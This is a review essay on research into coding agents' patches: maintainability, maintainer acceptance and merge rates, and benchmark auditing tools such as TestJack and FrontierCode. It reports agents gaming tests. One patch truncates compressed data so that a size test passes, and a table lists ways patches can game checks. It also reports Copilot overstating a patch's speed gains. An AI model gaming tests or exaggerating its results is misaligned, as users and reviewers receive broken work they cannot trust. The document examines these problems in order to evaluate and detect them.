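In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of agents' patches on later changes directly, by giving agents the same task twice, once on the developers' code and once on the agents' own. Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 episodes from 50 Python projects. Each episode consists of three real changes from a project's history, turned into tasks with hidden tests. For the second and third tasks, the agent starts one run from the developers' patches for the earlier tasks and the other from its own patches. Everything else is the same, and every task begins in a fresh session, so only the code carries over.

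An earlier test might fail because the developers later changed what the code should do. To rule this out, Pan and colleagues replayed the developers' patches in order and kept only the episodes in which all earlier tests continued to pass. In six cases a later patch deliberately changed the tested behaviour, so they dropped the outdated tests from that point on. Any failure of an earlier test in an agent's version is therefore caused by the agent's code.

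They ran five systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, with two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, which gave 1,996 pairs of runs on later tasks. Agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower on their own code (95% interval 4.1 to 7.2), and it was lower for all ten combinations of system and model. The gap grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third. On the first task, where both runs start from identical code, the success rate was 1.8 points higher in the runs that went on to use the agents' own code, so chance differences between runs don't explain the later loss.

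A stricter measure counts a task as solved only if all the tests from earlier tasks pass as well. By that measure, agents succeeded only on the developers' code in 346 pairs and only on their own code in 66. The difference is

$$\frac{66 - 346}{1{,}996} = -14.0 \text{ percentage points}$$

#### Where the loss comes from

Pan and colleagues then divided the pairs according to whether the agent's inherited code passed the earlier tests.

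| Agent's own code at the start | Pairs | Solved on developers' code | Solved on own code | Difference | Difference, new task only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 | −5.6 |
| Fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 | −7.6 |
| Passes earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 | −1.4 |
| Passes, and new task not already solved | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | +2.7 | −1.1 |

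("Solved" here is the stricter measure. Differences are in percentage points.)

Two-thirds of the inherited versions already failed earlier tests, and agents almost never fixed those failures. Part of the 21.9-point drop comes from the scoring, which counts a task as unsolved if an old failure remains, even though nobody asked the agent to fix it. But the agents' success rate on the new task alone was also 7.6 points lower on such code.

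A case from `unidiff`, a library that reads lists of code changes, shows how an agent's patch can make a later change fail. The first task was to add a function that reads the changes from a piece of text. The developer wrapped the text so that the library could read it like a file. Claude Code, running DeepSeek, split the text into lines instead. This removed the line endings, so its patch failed the hidden tests. The next task was to let another part of the library accept text too. The agent wrapped the text and passed when it started from the developer's code, but when it started from its own code, it copied the splitting method and failed. Agents copy insecure code from the surrounding project in much the same way.

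In 28% of these cases, the agent had produced no valid change for the preceding task, so the next run inherited unfinished work rather than a bad patch. The hidden tests also make the problem look worse than it would be in many projects, where developers add their tests to the repository and the next agent can run them. But agents rarely notice earlier errors on their own. *FeatureArc* (2026), a Tencent benchmark in which ten agents extended features over two to ten stages, reports that after a failed stage, agents missed the earlier error about 95% of the time.

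The disadvantage disappeared when the inherited code passed all earlier tests. Pan and colleagues also removed 10 pairs in which the agent's earlier work had already solved the new task and 18 they could not check. In the remaining 619, agents did 2.7 points better on their own code than on the developers' (95% interval −0.5 to +6.1). They conclude that agent-written code that passes earlier tests is as good a starting point as the developers' code, and that a disadvantage larger than half a point is unlikely.

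The half-point limit applies only to the stricter measure. For the new task alone, the estimate is −1.1 points, with an interval from −3.8 to +1.6, so a loss of three points is still possible. Pan and colleagues may also have missed some debt because of how they sorted the pairs. If an agent's first patch passes its tests but is so confusing that the agent breaks something during the second task, the third task starts from failing code. They then attribute any loss on the third task to inherited failures, although the confusing patch was the original cause.

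### Rewriting the code that the next task needs

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, reached a different result with code that passes its tests. They took tasks from SWE-bench Verified and three similar benchmarks. For each task, they emptied the relevant functions, leaving only their names and inputs, and had an agent rewrite them. They kept the rewritten version only if it passed all the pass-to-pass tests and still had the bug, or still lacked the feature, that the original issue described. The same agent then tried to resolve the original issue twice, once on its rewritten code and once on the developers' code.

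The agents did worse on agent code in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark. On the 406 issues usable for all four models, the average loss was 5.5 percentage points.

| Model | Loss on agent code (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| GLM 4.7 | 9.6 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5 | 0.0 |

The average loss was smallest for bug fixes (4.1 points) and largest for refactoring, or reorganising code without changing what it does (8.2 points). Across all the issues, an agent succeeded on only one version in 454 cases, and in 64% of those it was the human version. That split is too lopsided to be chance, although the cases are not all independent because some involve the same issues.

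Patel and colleagues found that the clearest predictors of these failures were small differences in how the agent's version checked its inputs and handled errors. The two versions passed the same tests but were not quite equivalent. The complexity and length of the inherited code generally did not predict the failures. This suggests that agents' patches make later changes harder partly because they behave slightly differently in ways no test covers, which is closer to a hidden bug than to untidy code.

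Memorization may account for some of the loss that Patel and colleagues measured. The developers' code and the fixes for it are public, and several models can reproduce SWE-bench fixes from memory. A memorized fix fits the original code better than a rewritten version of that code. SWE-Maintain also uses public code, but in that benchmark the developers' code had no advantage over agent code that passed the tests.

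### A missing interface

Some patches cause problems only when a later change needs something they removed. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from nushell, a command-line shell with its own programming language. In that language, `break` exits a loop, and the task was to make the compiler report an error when `break` appears outside one. The compiler already had a function, `is_in_loop()`, that checked whether code was inside a loop. Nushell's developers used it to check each `break`, with an exception for one situation that had caused false alarms.

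The agent deleted `is_in_loop()`, removed the checks and suppressed this type of error in every block of code. The tests still passed because another part of the compiler happened to catch a misplaced `break`. But the specification had required the deleted check, and anyone who later needs to know whether code is inside a loop will have to write the function again. Deng and colleagues found the problem by reading the patch. The case shows how a patch that passes its tests can make later changes harder, but they don't trace a later failure to it or measure the extra work.

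SWE-Maintain includes a similar case in which a later task did fail. The first task was to make `crontab`, a scheduling library, work with Python 3. The developer added one set of definitions, covering the whole file, for the names that Python 3 had dropped. Claude Code, running DeepSeek, corrected only the lines that the task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for the first two tasks. By the third, the file contained newer code that relied on the developer's definitions, and 8 of 10 tests failed in the agent's version because the names didn't exist. The experiment somewhat exaggerates the problem, since in a real project the people writing the newer code would have noticed the missing names.

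The wider results of SWE-Milestone also suggest that agents' patches harm later work mainly by breaking existing behaviour. It has 98 tasks from seven projects of 48,000 to 476,000 lines each. Agents scored over 80% when each task started from the developers' code, but when agents had to continue from their own code, the best scored only 38%. They kept adding new features at a fairly steady rate, while the features they had broken accumulated.

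### Why structural decline and a normal success rate can coexist

Orlanski and colleagues found that the structure of agents' code steadily gets worse, while Pan and colleagues found that agents work just as well on agent code that passes its tests. Both can be true because the link between structure and later success appears to be weak. In SlopCodeBench, erosion hardly predicted the next pass rate. In SWE-Maintain, none of six properties of the earlier patch, including its size and complexity, predicted when the agent's own code would cause a failure, although the analysis included only 36 such failures. Static quality scores of single patches are therefore a poor guide to whether the next agent will succeed.

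In SWE-Maintain, structural decline also has little opportunity to make later tasks harder. Its episodes have only three tasks, and the typical developers' patch changes 17 lines in a project of about 1,700. If the agents' patches are of similar length, an agent on its third task inherits about 34 lines that it wrote, or 2% of the project, whereas in SlopCodeBench the agent wrote every line. More than a quarter of the later tasks in SWE-Maintain are also unrelated to the earlier ones, while Patel and colleagues chose follow-on tasks that concern functions the agent had rewritten. This may explain much of the difference between the two studies' results.

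The size of a project probably matters too. An agent can read all of a 1,700-line project before it starts, so bad organisation does little harm. In a project of 300,000 lines, it has to guess where to look, and can more easily miss a misplaced function or a forgotten copy of one. The largest loss that Patel and colleagues measured, 13.1 points for GLM 4.7, was on SWE-Bench Pro, whose tasks come from professional projects and often involve several files. But none of these studies varied project size on its own.

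The cases in which agent code passes all earlier tests also involve easier tasks or easier projects. When building on the developers' code, agents solved 54% of the later tasks in this group, compared with 24% in the group with failures. A short, correct patch to a simple problem leaves little room for bad design, so the finding of no disadvantage may not apply to a difficult feature that an agent barely got past the tests.

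All of these experiments also had an agent do the later work. The same code could slow down a human team much more, because a person has to work out what a 240-line function does and remember it, while an agent can reread it in seconds at every session. Patel and colleagues considered having people do the follow-on tasks but decided against it because they would have had to recruit many developers. The closest evidence about people comes from maintainers' reviews of such patches.

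## Would maintainers accept the patches that pass?

Maintainers often would not accept a test-passing patch as the agent first submits it. In a study by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, maintainers accepted about 40% of the agents' test-passing patches, compared with 68% of human patches that their own projects had already merged. In everyday use, projects accept from about 30% to almost 90% of agents' pull requests, depending heavily on who opens the request and in which project.

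### A blind review of 296 patches

For its March 2026 study, METR took patches that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified in Epoch AI's runs. The agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Four active maintainers reviewed 296 of the patches. Two work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation generator Sphinx, and one on the testing tool pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Most of the fixes are small, and the human patches in the sample changed about 17 lines on average.

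METR's counts for the five models add up to 265 patches that had passed the tests. The other 31 had failed, and METR used them to check whether maintainers would accept patches that fail the tests. This was the case for only 1 of the 27 issues involved, so the main results assume that maintainers would reject every failing patch.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human reference patches. They knew that people had written some of the patches, but not which ones. Every patch appeared as a pull request in a private copy of the project as it stood at the time of the issue. As allowances for the agents, METR removed leftover debugging files and told the maintainers to ignore missing tests. The maintainers accepted each patch or requested changes, gave the main reason for any refusal, and estimated how close the patch was to being mergeable.

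### Why 34% counts as 50%

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although their projects had merged all of them. On average they considered these patches about 90% of the way to mergeable, so many of the refusals probably came down to taste or to standards that had changed since. An agent shouldn't lose points for that, so METR divides its acceptance rate $a$ by the human rate $h$:

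$$\text{adjusted rate} = \frac{a}{h} = \frac{34\%}{68\%} = 50\%$$

The test score needs no such correction because all the human patches pass the tests. If an agent passes the tests on 60% of its tasks and maintainers accept its patches on 34%, the raw gap is 26 percentage points and the adjusted gap is 10.

METR reports that the average gap across the five models was 34.9 points raw and 24.2 points adjusted. Together these two figures imply the approximate rates behind them:

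| | Raw | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks whose patch passes the tests | 58% | 58% |
| Tasks whose patch maintainers accept | 23% | 33% |
| Gap (percentage points) | 34.9 | 24.2 |
| Accepted share of passing patches | 39% | 58% |

METR's summary that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches is based on the adjusted rates. LeadDev, a publication for software managers, reports that they would reject between half and two-thirds, depending on the model, which matches the raw rates.

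The adjustment rests on only 47 human patches, and METR's margins of error don't include the uncertainty from this small sample. The true acceptance rate for human patches could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 29 points. The maintainers may also have recognised some human patches from their own projects and judged them more leniently, which would make the adjusted gap too large.

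METR also tried a more lenient standard, accepting any patch the maintainer thought was more than 80% of the way to mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met it, and the agents' raw gap was still 23.8 points. On the original standard, the adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the difference between projects may reflect one person's strictness.

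### Are newer models' patches more acceptable?

METR estimates that the adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score. The evidence is weak because the estimate comes from only five models and, with a standard error of 5.5 points, is not statistically significant. Among models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the adjusted acceptance rate rose faster than the test score.

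Even if the difference is real, newer models' passing patches aren't necessarily worse. METR's figures imply that test scores rose by about 28 points a year and adjusted acceptance by about 18. If maintainers had accepted 58% of each model's passing patches, acceptance would have risen by only about 16 points a year.

Entropic Thoughts' blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* goes further, concluding from the same data that models' programming ability had not improved for over a year. The post predicts each model's acceptance rate from the other four. A constant rate predicted slightly better than a rising line, with a mean squared error of 0.0100 against 0.0129. But those are typical errors of about 10 and 11 percentage points, and with only five models a constant rate can easily predict better by chance.

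A commenter on LessWrong objected that the five models in *Are LLMs not getting better?* mix flagships with cheaper ones, and that the series stops just before a jump in quality with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The post concedes that nobody had measured merge rates as carefully for models after Sonnet 4.5.

### Why the maintainers refused

The review form offered three main reasons for a refusal:

- The patch does not fix the issue, or the fix has bugs.
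- It breaks other code in the project.
- The code is of poor quality, for example because it is long-winded or ignores the project's standards.

Maintainers' reasons for rejecting passing patches varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that did not do what the issue asked. Maintainers accepted not many more patches from Opus 4 than from 3.7 Sonnet. Opus 4 mostly improved by producing more patches that passed the tests and failed only on code quality. Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models.

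The reported share of passing patches that maintainers would refuse, about half, is not the rate of non-functional regressions. Many refusals were for functional errors that the tests had missed, as The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* points out. Not every complaint about quality describes a regression either, since a maintainer may refuse a patch for breaking a naming rule. The form also had no separate category for security or speed, so the study can't show how often either was the problem.

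### First drafts against finished work

The people who wrote the human patches in METR's study had usually been able to test them, show them to reviewers and revise them before the project merged them, whereas each agent had one attempt and no feedback. METR acknowledges this difference and says that it isn't comparing agents and people under equal conditions. It thinks better prompts and feedback could probably fix many of the quality problems. It claims only that an agent that scores 60% on SWE-bench Verified would not resolve 60% of real issues to a maintainer's satisfaction.

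That answer is enough to interpret a benchmark score. It doesn't show whether an agent's first draft is worse than a person's, because METR had no human first drafts to compare with the agents'.

Agents in real projects do get feedback. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) inspected 717 agent pull requests for *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* and found that 15.4% of the merged ones had needed comments or direct changes from a reviewer. In a study of Claude Code by Watanabe and colleagues, which Qi and colleagues cite, people revised nearly half of the requests before merging them.

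METR's maintainers also worked without continuous integration, the automatic checks that run on every pull request. In a live project, an agent could have used these checks to correct some style errors and failures before a person looked at the patch. The issues were old, the agents all used the same basic setup, and the newest model dates from September 2025.

### Acceptance in real projects

Studies of public pull requests include newer agents, but merge decisions are an imperfect measure of code quality because a project can reject good code or merge bad code for unrelated reasons.

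The largest recent study concerns infrastructure code, the files that set up a system's servers, networks and access rights. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) analysed 349,156 pull requests from January 2025 to May 2026. It calls an agent "disclosed" if the agent's own account opened the request or the request carries the agent's signature. An agent is "silent" if only traces in the commits reveal it, usually in a request that a developer opened.

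| Pull requests | Agents merged | People merged |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure, disclosed agents (Barrak and colleagues) | 76.3% | 78.9% |
| Infrastructure, silent agents (Barrak and colleagues) | 87.4% | 78.9% |
| Speed improvements (Peng, Calvo and colleagues) | 54.4% | 73.3% |
| All kinds, five projects, early 2025 (Qi and colleagues) | 41% | 80% |

The silent agents' lead in merge rate comes from the projects they work in. Projects with silent-agent requests merge 86.2% of people's requests, compared with 75.6% in other projects. Within the same project, after allowing for size and date, the merge rate was 4.0 percentage points lower for silent agents' requests than for people's, and 10.4 points lower for disclosed agents' requests. The type of change did not explain either gap.

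Merge rates vary with who opens the pull request, even for a single agent. Projects merged 86.6% of the infrastructure pull requests in which a developer submitted Copilot's work, but 70.3% of those that Copilot opened itself. Developers may submit only the work they have already checked, so this difference doesn't prove that maintainers are biased against agents.

For pull requests meant to improve speed, Qi and colleagues found merge rates of 73% for Codex and Claude Code, 50% for Copilot, 42% for Cursor and 30% for Devin. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026), which uses an earlier dataset covering all kinds of change, reports higher rates, from 85.8% for Codex to 55.0% for Copilot. Neither set of rates ranks the agents by code quality, because a developer who uses Codex usually opens and merges the pull request personally, while Copilot and Devin have to wait for somebody else to merge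 theirs.

The same difference explains much of the gap in the five projects, where nearly all the agent requests came from Devin. Another person approved 35% of the agents' requests and 53% of the people's. Projects merged 95% of the agents' approved requests and 96% of the people's. They also merged 12% of the agents' unapproved requests and 61% of the people's, mostly because people merged their own. If only merges by someone other than the author count, the merge rate was 39% for agents and 35% for people.

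In one of these projects, crewAI, Devin proposed deleting two lines that it said duplicated information in a model's prompt. Nobody approved the change, and Devin closed it for inactivity after eight days. Four weeks later a developer proposed the same deletion, got an approval within seven minutes and merged it seven minutes after that.

A rejection is poor evidence that a patch is bad. Peralta and colleagues could attribute only 35.7% of rejections to a clear failure by the agent. Another 31.2% resulted from the project's workflow, and 33.1% had no visible reason. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined 600 rejected pull requests by hand and found that the largest group (38%) had received no meaningful attention from a human reviewer.

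Revert rates give a partial check on merged patches. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that projects reverted Codex's merged requests within 90 days at about half the human rate and Devin's at about 1.3 times the human rate, while the other three agents did not differ measurably from people. But somebody has to notice a problem before reverting a patch, and a slow function or a security hole can go unnoticed for much longer than 90 days. Barrak and colleagues compared 2,645 agent requests with human ones from the same project and period, and found that about 10% of each group introduced a pattern that tends to waste resources or make infrastructure harder to manage.

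### What a reviewer can see by reading

A reader can judge a patch's style and scope from the patch itself, for example by seeing that it edits unrelated files or adds a caching service for a problem that needed two lines. Qi and colleagues gave a Claude Opus model 40 pairs of speed improvements, each pair containing one merged and one rejected change by the same agent in the same project. With the outcomes hidden, the model chose the merged change in 33 pairs, often because the rejected one added more complexity. Some outcomes may have been in its training data, but the result suggests that careful reading can detect much of what separates merged changes from rejected ones.

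Other flaws, such as a duplicate of an existing helper function, are visible only to someone who knows the rest of the project. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, found that 6.5% of 92,042 review comments on agents' patches named existing code outside the patch. One reviewer pointed out that the project more commonly used a different function, defined in a file the agent had not touched. The true share is probably higher, because the study's automatic method misses many such references.

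Reviewers write much less about security and performance than about function and logic. In *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code*, Haider and Zimmermann (2026) sorted about 19,000 comments on agents' pull requests. Function and logic accounted for 38.5%, style for 10.3%, security for 2.9% and performance for about 1%. The shares vary with the setting. In 18,000 reviews analysed in *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026), 19.1% of the human reviewers' comments concerned security and 6.6% performance. Neither study shows how many flaws the reviewers overlooked.

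A slowdown often depends on how much data the program handles. The patch doesn't show this, but reviewers can at least ask about performance. When Copilot proposed storing certain values in a graphics add-on for the game Skyrim, a reviewer asked what this would save in practice. Copilot conceded that the gains were much smaller than it had first described, and the pull request was closed four hours after it was opened.

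A subtle vulnerability may also appear only under conditions that no one reading the code thinks of. Qi and colleagues re-ran one merged performance patch that changed a rate limiter, which stops a client from sending too many requests. With the new code, a blocked client could get through again once more than 1,024 clients were active. The project's tests never used that many.

Security experts catch some of these flaws when they have a correct fix for comparison. In *SecProbe* (2026), a benchmark of vulnerability repairs, experts judged 8 of 100 test-passing patches incomplete. They read only the patches that a language model had rated twice with scores more than 20 points apart on a 100-point scale, so they may have missed other incomplete patches.

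Many agent patches never get a careful reading. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests have no record of human review. In 391 mostly small Java projects, *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) found that the median time to merge a pull request was 0.6 hours when an agent had helped write it and 9.7 hours when people had written it alone.

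## How can an evaluation measure security, speed and maintainability?

No single method measures all three properties well. A maintainer's review covers the widest range of problems, but it takes up skilled people's time, and reviewers seldom comment on security or speed. Automatic tools take less of that time but cover fewer problems, so an evaluation has to combine several methods.

### What each instrument finds and misses

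| Instrument | Finds | Misses | How a patch can game it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added tests of behaviour | Wrong or missing results | Slow, unsafe or untidy code that gives right results | Treat the tested inputs as special cases | Writing tests that accept every valid fix |
| Security tests and exploits | Attacks that work | Weaknesses for which nobody wrote an attack | Block only the known attack | An expert, or a past repair, for each weakness |
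| Analyzer before and after the patch | Patterns on the tool's list | Missing checks, bad design | Reword the code so that the rule no longer matches | People to weed out false alarms |
| Measured workloads | Slowness or memory use on chosen inputs | Slowness on other inputs | Store the answers to repeated calls | Realistic inputs, quiet machines, many runs |
| Executable rules | Missing documentation, long or complex functions | Whether the documentation and the design are any good | Add comments that state the obvious | Writing the rules (running them is cheap) |
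| Rubrics graded by people or models | Readability, scope, fit with the project | Flaws that don't show in the patch | Pad the patch, if the grader is a model | Experts' time, or checks on the model |
| Later tasks on the agent's own code | Harm to later changes | Harm that takes many changes to appear | Hard to game, since the next task is unknown | Two full agent runs per comparison |

A working attack proves that a program is vulnerable, but a failed one rules out only that attack. Passing the security tests in SusVibes is also limited evidence of security, because those tests mostly check for one past flaw per task. The presence or absence of analyzer warnings is weak evidence, because many warnings are harmless, and CodeQL and CodeScene gave conflicting results on whether developers or agents write worse patches. Timing can reliably detect a patch that makes a program take twice as long,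 but not a difference of half a per cent.

If developers choose or train agents by one automatic measure, they will favour whatever raises it, even if nobody plans to cheat. In the studies that Kadam reviewed, some fixes passed the analyzer but did not satisfy human reviewers. In Kadam's own tests, security techniques reduced analyzer warnings far more often than they raised the share of code that was both working and secure. An evaluation is harder to game if it includes a measure that nobody used to choose or train the agent.

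Running later tasks on an agent's code is the most direct test of maintainability, but it needs many runs because the effect is small. SWE-Maintain ran each later task on both the agents' and the developers' code, and the outcome differed in about a fifth of the pairs. At that rate, a study needs more than 600 pairs to reliably detect a drop of five percentage points in the success rate.

### Searching for gaps in the tests

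Whichever instrument an evaluator uses, it helps to remove the passing patches that don't do what the task asked. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, automate this step. A language model (GPT-5.5) examines each passing patch and tries to write a test that the patch fails. Since a new test can itself be wrong, a failure counts only if the test $t$ meets all three of these conditions:

- $t$ checks something that the task requires,
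- the project passes $t$ with the reference patch, and
- the project fails $t$ with the agent's patch.

The behaviour must be one the task requires, because otherwise the audit would penalize harmless differences from the reference patch. Running the test on the reference patch guards against tests whose expected results are wrong.

The model works as an agent inside the benchmark's own software environment. It

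1. sets up three copies of the project, one with the agent's patch, one with the reference patch and one with neither,
2. splits the task description into separate requirements and notes which ones the benchmark's tests cover,
3. looks in the patch for code that no test runs, for expected answers written into the program, and for other defects, including security problems,
4. writes a test for each suspected fault and runs it on the copies, and
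5. reports what is wrong and why the benchmark's tests missed it.

A second agent then checks the new tests against the task description alone and removes any that require something that isn't in the description.

One of the audited patches is for a task in DeepSWE, a benchmark whose builders wrote the tasks from scratch. A test for this task checks that one piece of compressed data is shorter than another. The patch cuts off the end of the data whenever it would be too long, with a comment that begins "Just force it to be strictly smaller". The test passes, but no program can decompress the truncated data.

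| Benchmark | Passing patches | Refuted | Resolved rate before | Resolved rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4% | 36.4% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7% | 25.8% |
| All five benchmarks | 4,487 | 34.4% | 50.6% | 33.2% |

The headline figure of 34.4% depends heavily on DeepSWE, which supplied 63% of the passing patches and 80% of the refuted ones. DeepSWE's builders wrote its tests by hand to avoid weak ones, so careful test-writing evidently isn't enough for large tasks with many requirements. The 7.6% for SWE-bench Verified, which comes from GPT-5.6 Sol alone, is well below the one in five that *SWE-ABS* reports, partly because the studies examined different agents. Yao and colleagues also argue that SWE-ABS, which derives its tests from the reference patch, can reject choices the task leaves open, such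 as the wording of an error message.

The published costs imply that the full audit costs about $9 per patch on the three benchmarks where Yao and colleagues also tried a cheaper version. The cheaper version audits up to three patches per task and reruns every accepted test on the task's other patches. It costs 85% less and finds 72% of the patches that the full audit refutes, but only 49% of its rejections match the full audit's. Yao and colleagues attribute the mismatches mainly to vague task descriptions, which let one debatable test reject many patches. The cheaper version could be used to pick patches for closer inspection, but it is too unreliable to correct a leaderboard.

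TestJack can confirm a security flaw only if the reference patch avoids the flaw and the task states or implies that the code must be safe. A slow patch fails only if a test sets a time limit, and a patch that needlessly duplicates a helper function fails no test. For speed and maintainability, TestJack therefore serves mostly to filter the patches that other tools then measure.

### Ninety-two rules

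A program can also check some qualities of code without running it. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) wrote 92 rules for such checks in *SWE-NFI*, drawing on research papers, developers' discussions and Python's style guides. ("NFI" stands for non-functional improvement, a change that makes code better without changing what it does.) The rules cover documentation, error handling, library use, coding style and logic patterns, but not security or speed.

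Each of the 188 tasks comes from a pull request that a project merged. The agent receives the old code and a request, such as to add descriptions and type annotations to a file without changing its behaviour. It doesn't see the rules. If its version passes checks, written for that task, that key properties of the old code are still there, a program counts how many rules the code satisfies. For aspect $p$ with $T_p$ rules, of which code $c$ satisfies $P_p(c)$, the improvement is

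$$I_p = \frac{P_p(c_{\text{after}}) - P_p(c_{\text{before}})}{T_p}$$

In one documentation task, Claude Code's version satisfied four more of the 19 rules than the old code (21.05 percentage points), and Codex's satisfied two more (10.53 percentage points). Both added type annotations and descriptions, but Claude Code described more of the file.

| Aspect | Rules | Example of a rule | Codex | Claude Code | Aider with GPT-4.1 | Developers |
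|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 19 | No empty descriptions | 6.8 | 7.4 | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Error handling | 12 | No clause that catches every error | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Library use | 22 | No outdated functions | 1.6 | 1.4 | −1.1 | 1.1 |
| Coding style | 25 | Function names in lower case with underscores | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Logic patterns | 14 | Complexity of at most 10 per function | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

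(Figures are average improvements in percentage points. Codex ran GPT-5.3 Codex, and Claude Code ran Claude Sonnet 4.6.)

The agents matched or beat the developers on several aspects, but all eight combinations of agent and model did worse than the developers on logic patterns. The agents had more trouble preserving the program's behaviour. Even with Claude Code, which did best, 30% of valid outputs failed a preservation check. Three combinations that used mini-SWE-agent, a small successor to SWE-agent, passed the checks only 5% to 12% of the time. The same three models passed 59% to 67% of the time in another framework, Aider, so mini-SWE-agent probably caused most of those failures.

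Selection weakens the comparison between agents and developers. Xue and colleagues began with 226,955 changed files from pull requests whose wording suggested this kind of improvement. The rule score rose in 6,775 of them, fell in 7,566 and stayed the same in 211,914. The study kept only files where it had risen, so the developers' averages leave out changes that didn't improve the score. The agents' averages leave out every attempt that failed the checks, which may remove the harder tasks.

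The differences are also small. One logic rule is worth 7.1 points, so the gap between Codex (1.3) and the developers (1.5) equals one rule across about 36 tasks. The developers' average is far below the value of one rule, which suggests that the averages include many tasks aimed at other aspects.

The rules are so coarse that 93% of the developers' changes left the score unchanged. An agent can satisfy a rule by cutting a function's complexity from 11 to 10, but gets no credit for cutting it from 40 to 11. A description that only repeats the function's name satisfies the rule against empty descriptions. But the rules always give the same result on the same code, which makes them useful for detecting regressions. An evaluator could run them before and after ordinary bug fixes, where a negative $I_p$ would show that a patch broke more rules than it repaired.

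### Rubrics that maintainers write

Much of what a maintainer cares about depends on the project and doesn't fit a general rule. For *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) had more than 20 maintainers of open-source projects write 150 tasks for their own projects, along with the criteria for accepting a patch. Each task took over 40 hours of expert work, for a total of over 6,000 hours. Lu, Pan and colleagues work for Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin and so has a commercial interest in how the benchmark ranks agents.

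The grading combines six kinds of check:

- The grading program adds hidden tests to the project and runs them.
- It runs the project's own build, style and regression checks.
- It runs the tests that the agent wrote on the old code, where they must fail. A test that passes there doesn't detect the bug.
- Where valid solutions can differ in names or wording, a language model adapts the hidden tests to the agent's patch before they run.
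- A program checks which files the patch changes and how many lines it adds. Sometimes a model also checks that the change stays within a particular function.
- A model reads the patch with a written question about its quality and gives a score, which must reach a threshold.

The maintainer marks each criterion as a blocker or a non-blocker. A blocker is a fault that would stop a merge, which may include slowness or unrelated edits as well as wrong results. Readability and similar matters are usually non-blockers. If $x_i$ is 1 when a patch meets criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_i$ is the weight of that criterion, then

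$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the patch fails any blocker} \\[4pt] \dfrac{\sum_i w_i x_i}{\sum_i w_i} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Each model attempts every task five times at each level of reasoning effort, and its published score is the average at its best level. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50.

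One task shows what such a rubric can catch. The agent had to write a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it for every warning in a C++ program. When a warning had several lines, Opus 4.8's code sent the first through the new function and the rest directly to the error output. The user sees the same text as if every line had gone through the function. But if a developer later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the warning will be split between the file and the error output. The maintainer made this a blocker, so the patch scored zero. Another maintainer might have merged the patch and left a comment.

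To test the rubrics, the task writers tried to earn a passing score with a deliberately bad solution and checked that a valid but unusual one could pass. Devin looked for further loopholes. Each task writer also wrote four solutions of different quality to check that the scores spread out properly.

Lu and colleagues state the result in two ways. They report a false positive rate 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's, where a false positive is a wrong patch that the grading accepts. They also report 81% fewer misclassifications than "other leading benchmarks", and misclassifications would also include good patches that the grading rejects. A relative figure doesn't show how many errors remain. If TestJack's 29.2% for SWE-Bench Pro were the starting point, an 81% cut would leave about 5.5%. Outsiders can't easily check the claim because Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent models from training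 on them.

#### What changed in version 2.0

According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, version 1.1 gave zero to any run in which the agent had looked up the solution online. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, released in October 2026, was the larger revision. It draws on 55% more projects, has 43% more blockers and adds tasks about security and speed. Its reference patches change 67% more files and 89% more lines than those in version 1.1.

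The new version also puts more weight on requirements that the agent has to infer. For example, if the task reports a bug in one part of the code and a related part has the same bug, a thorough patch fixes both. Cognition contrasts this with a task from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0. That task tells the agent to make a graph library at least 5,000 times faster and describes the size and type of graph in the hidden timing test. Such a task tests whether an agent can speed up a program when asked, but not whether it slows programs down when the task doesn't mention speed.

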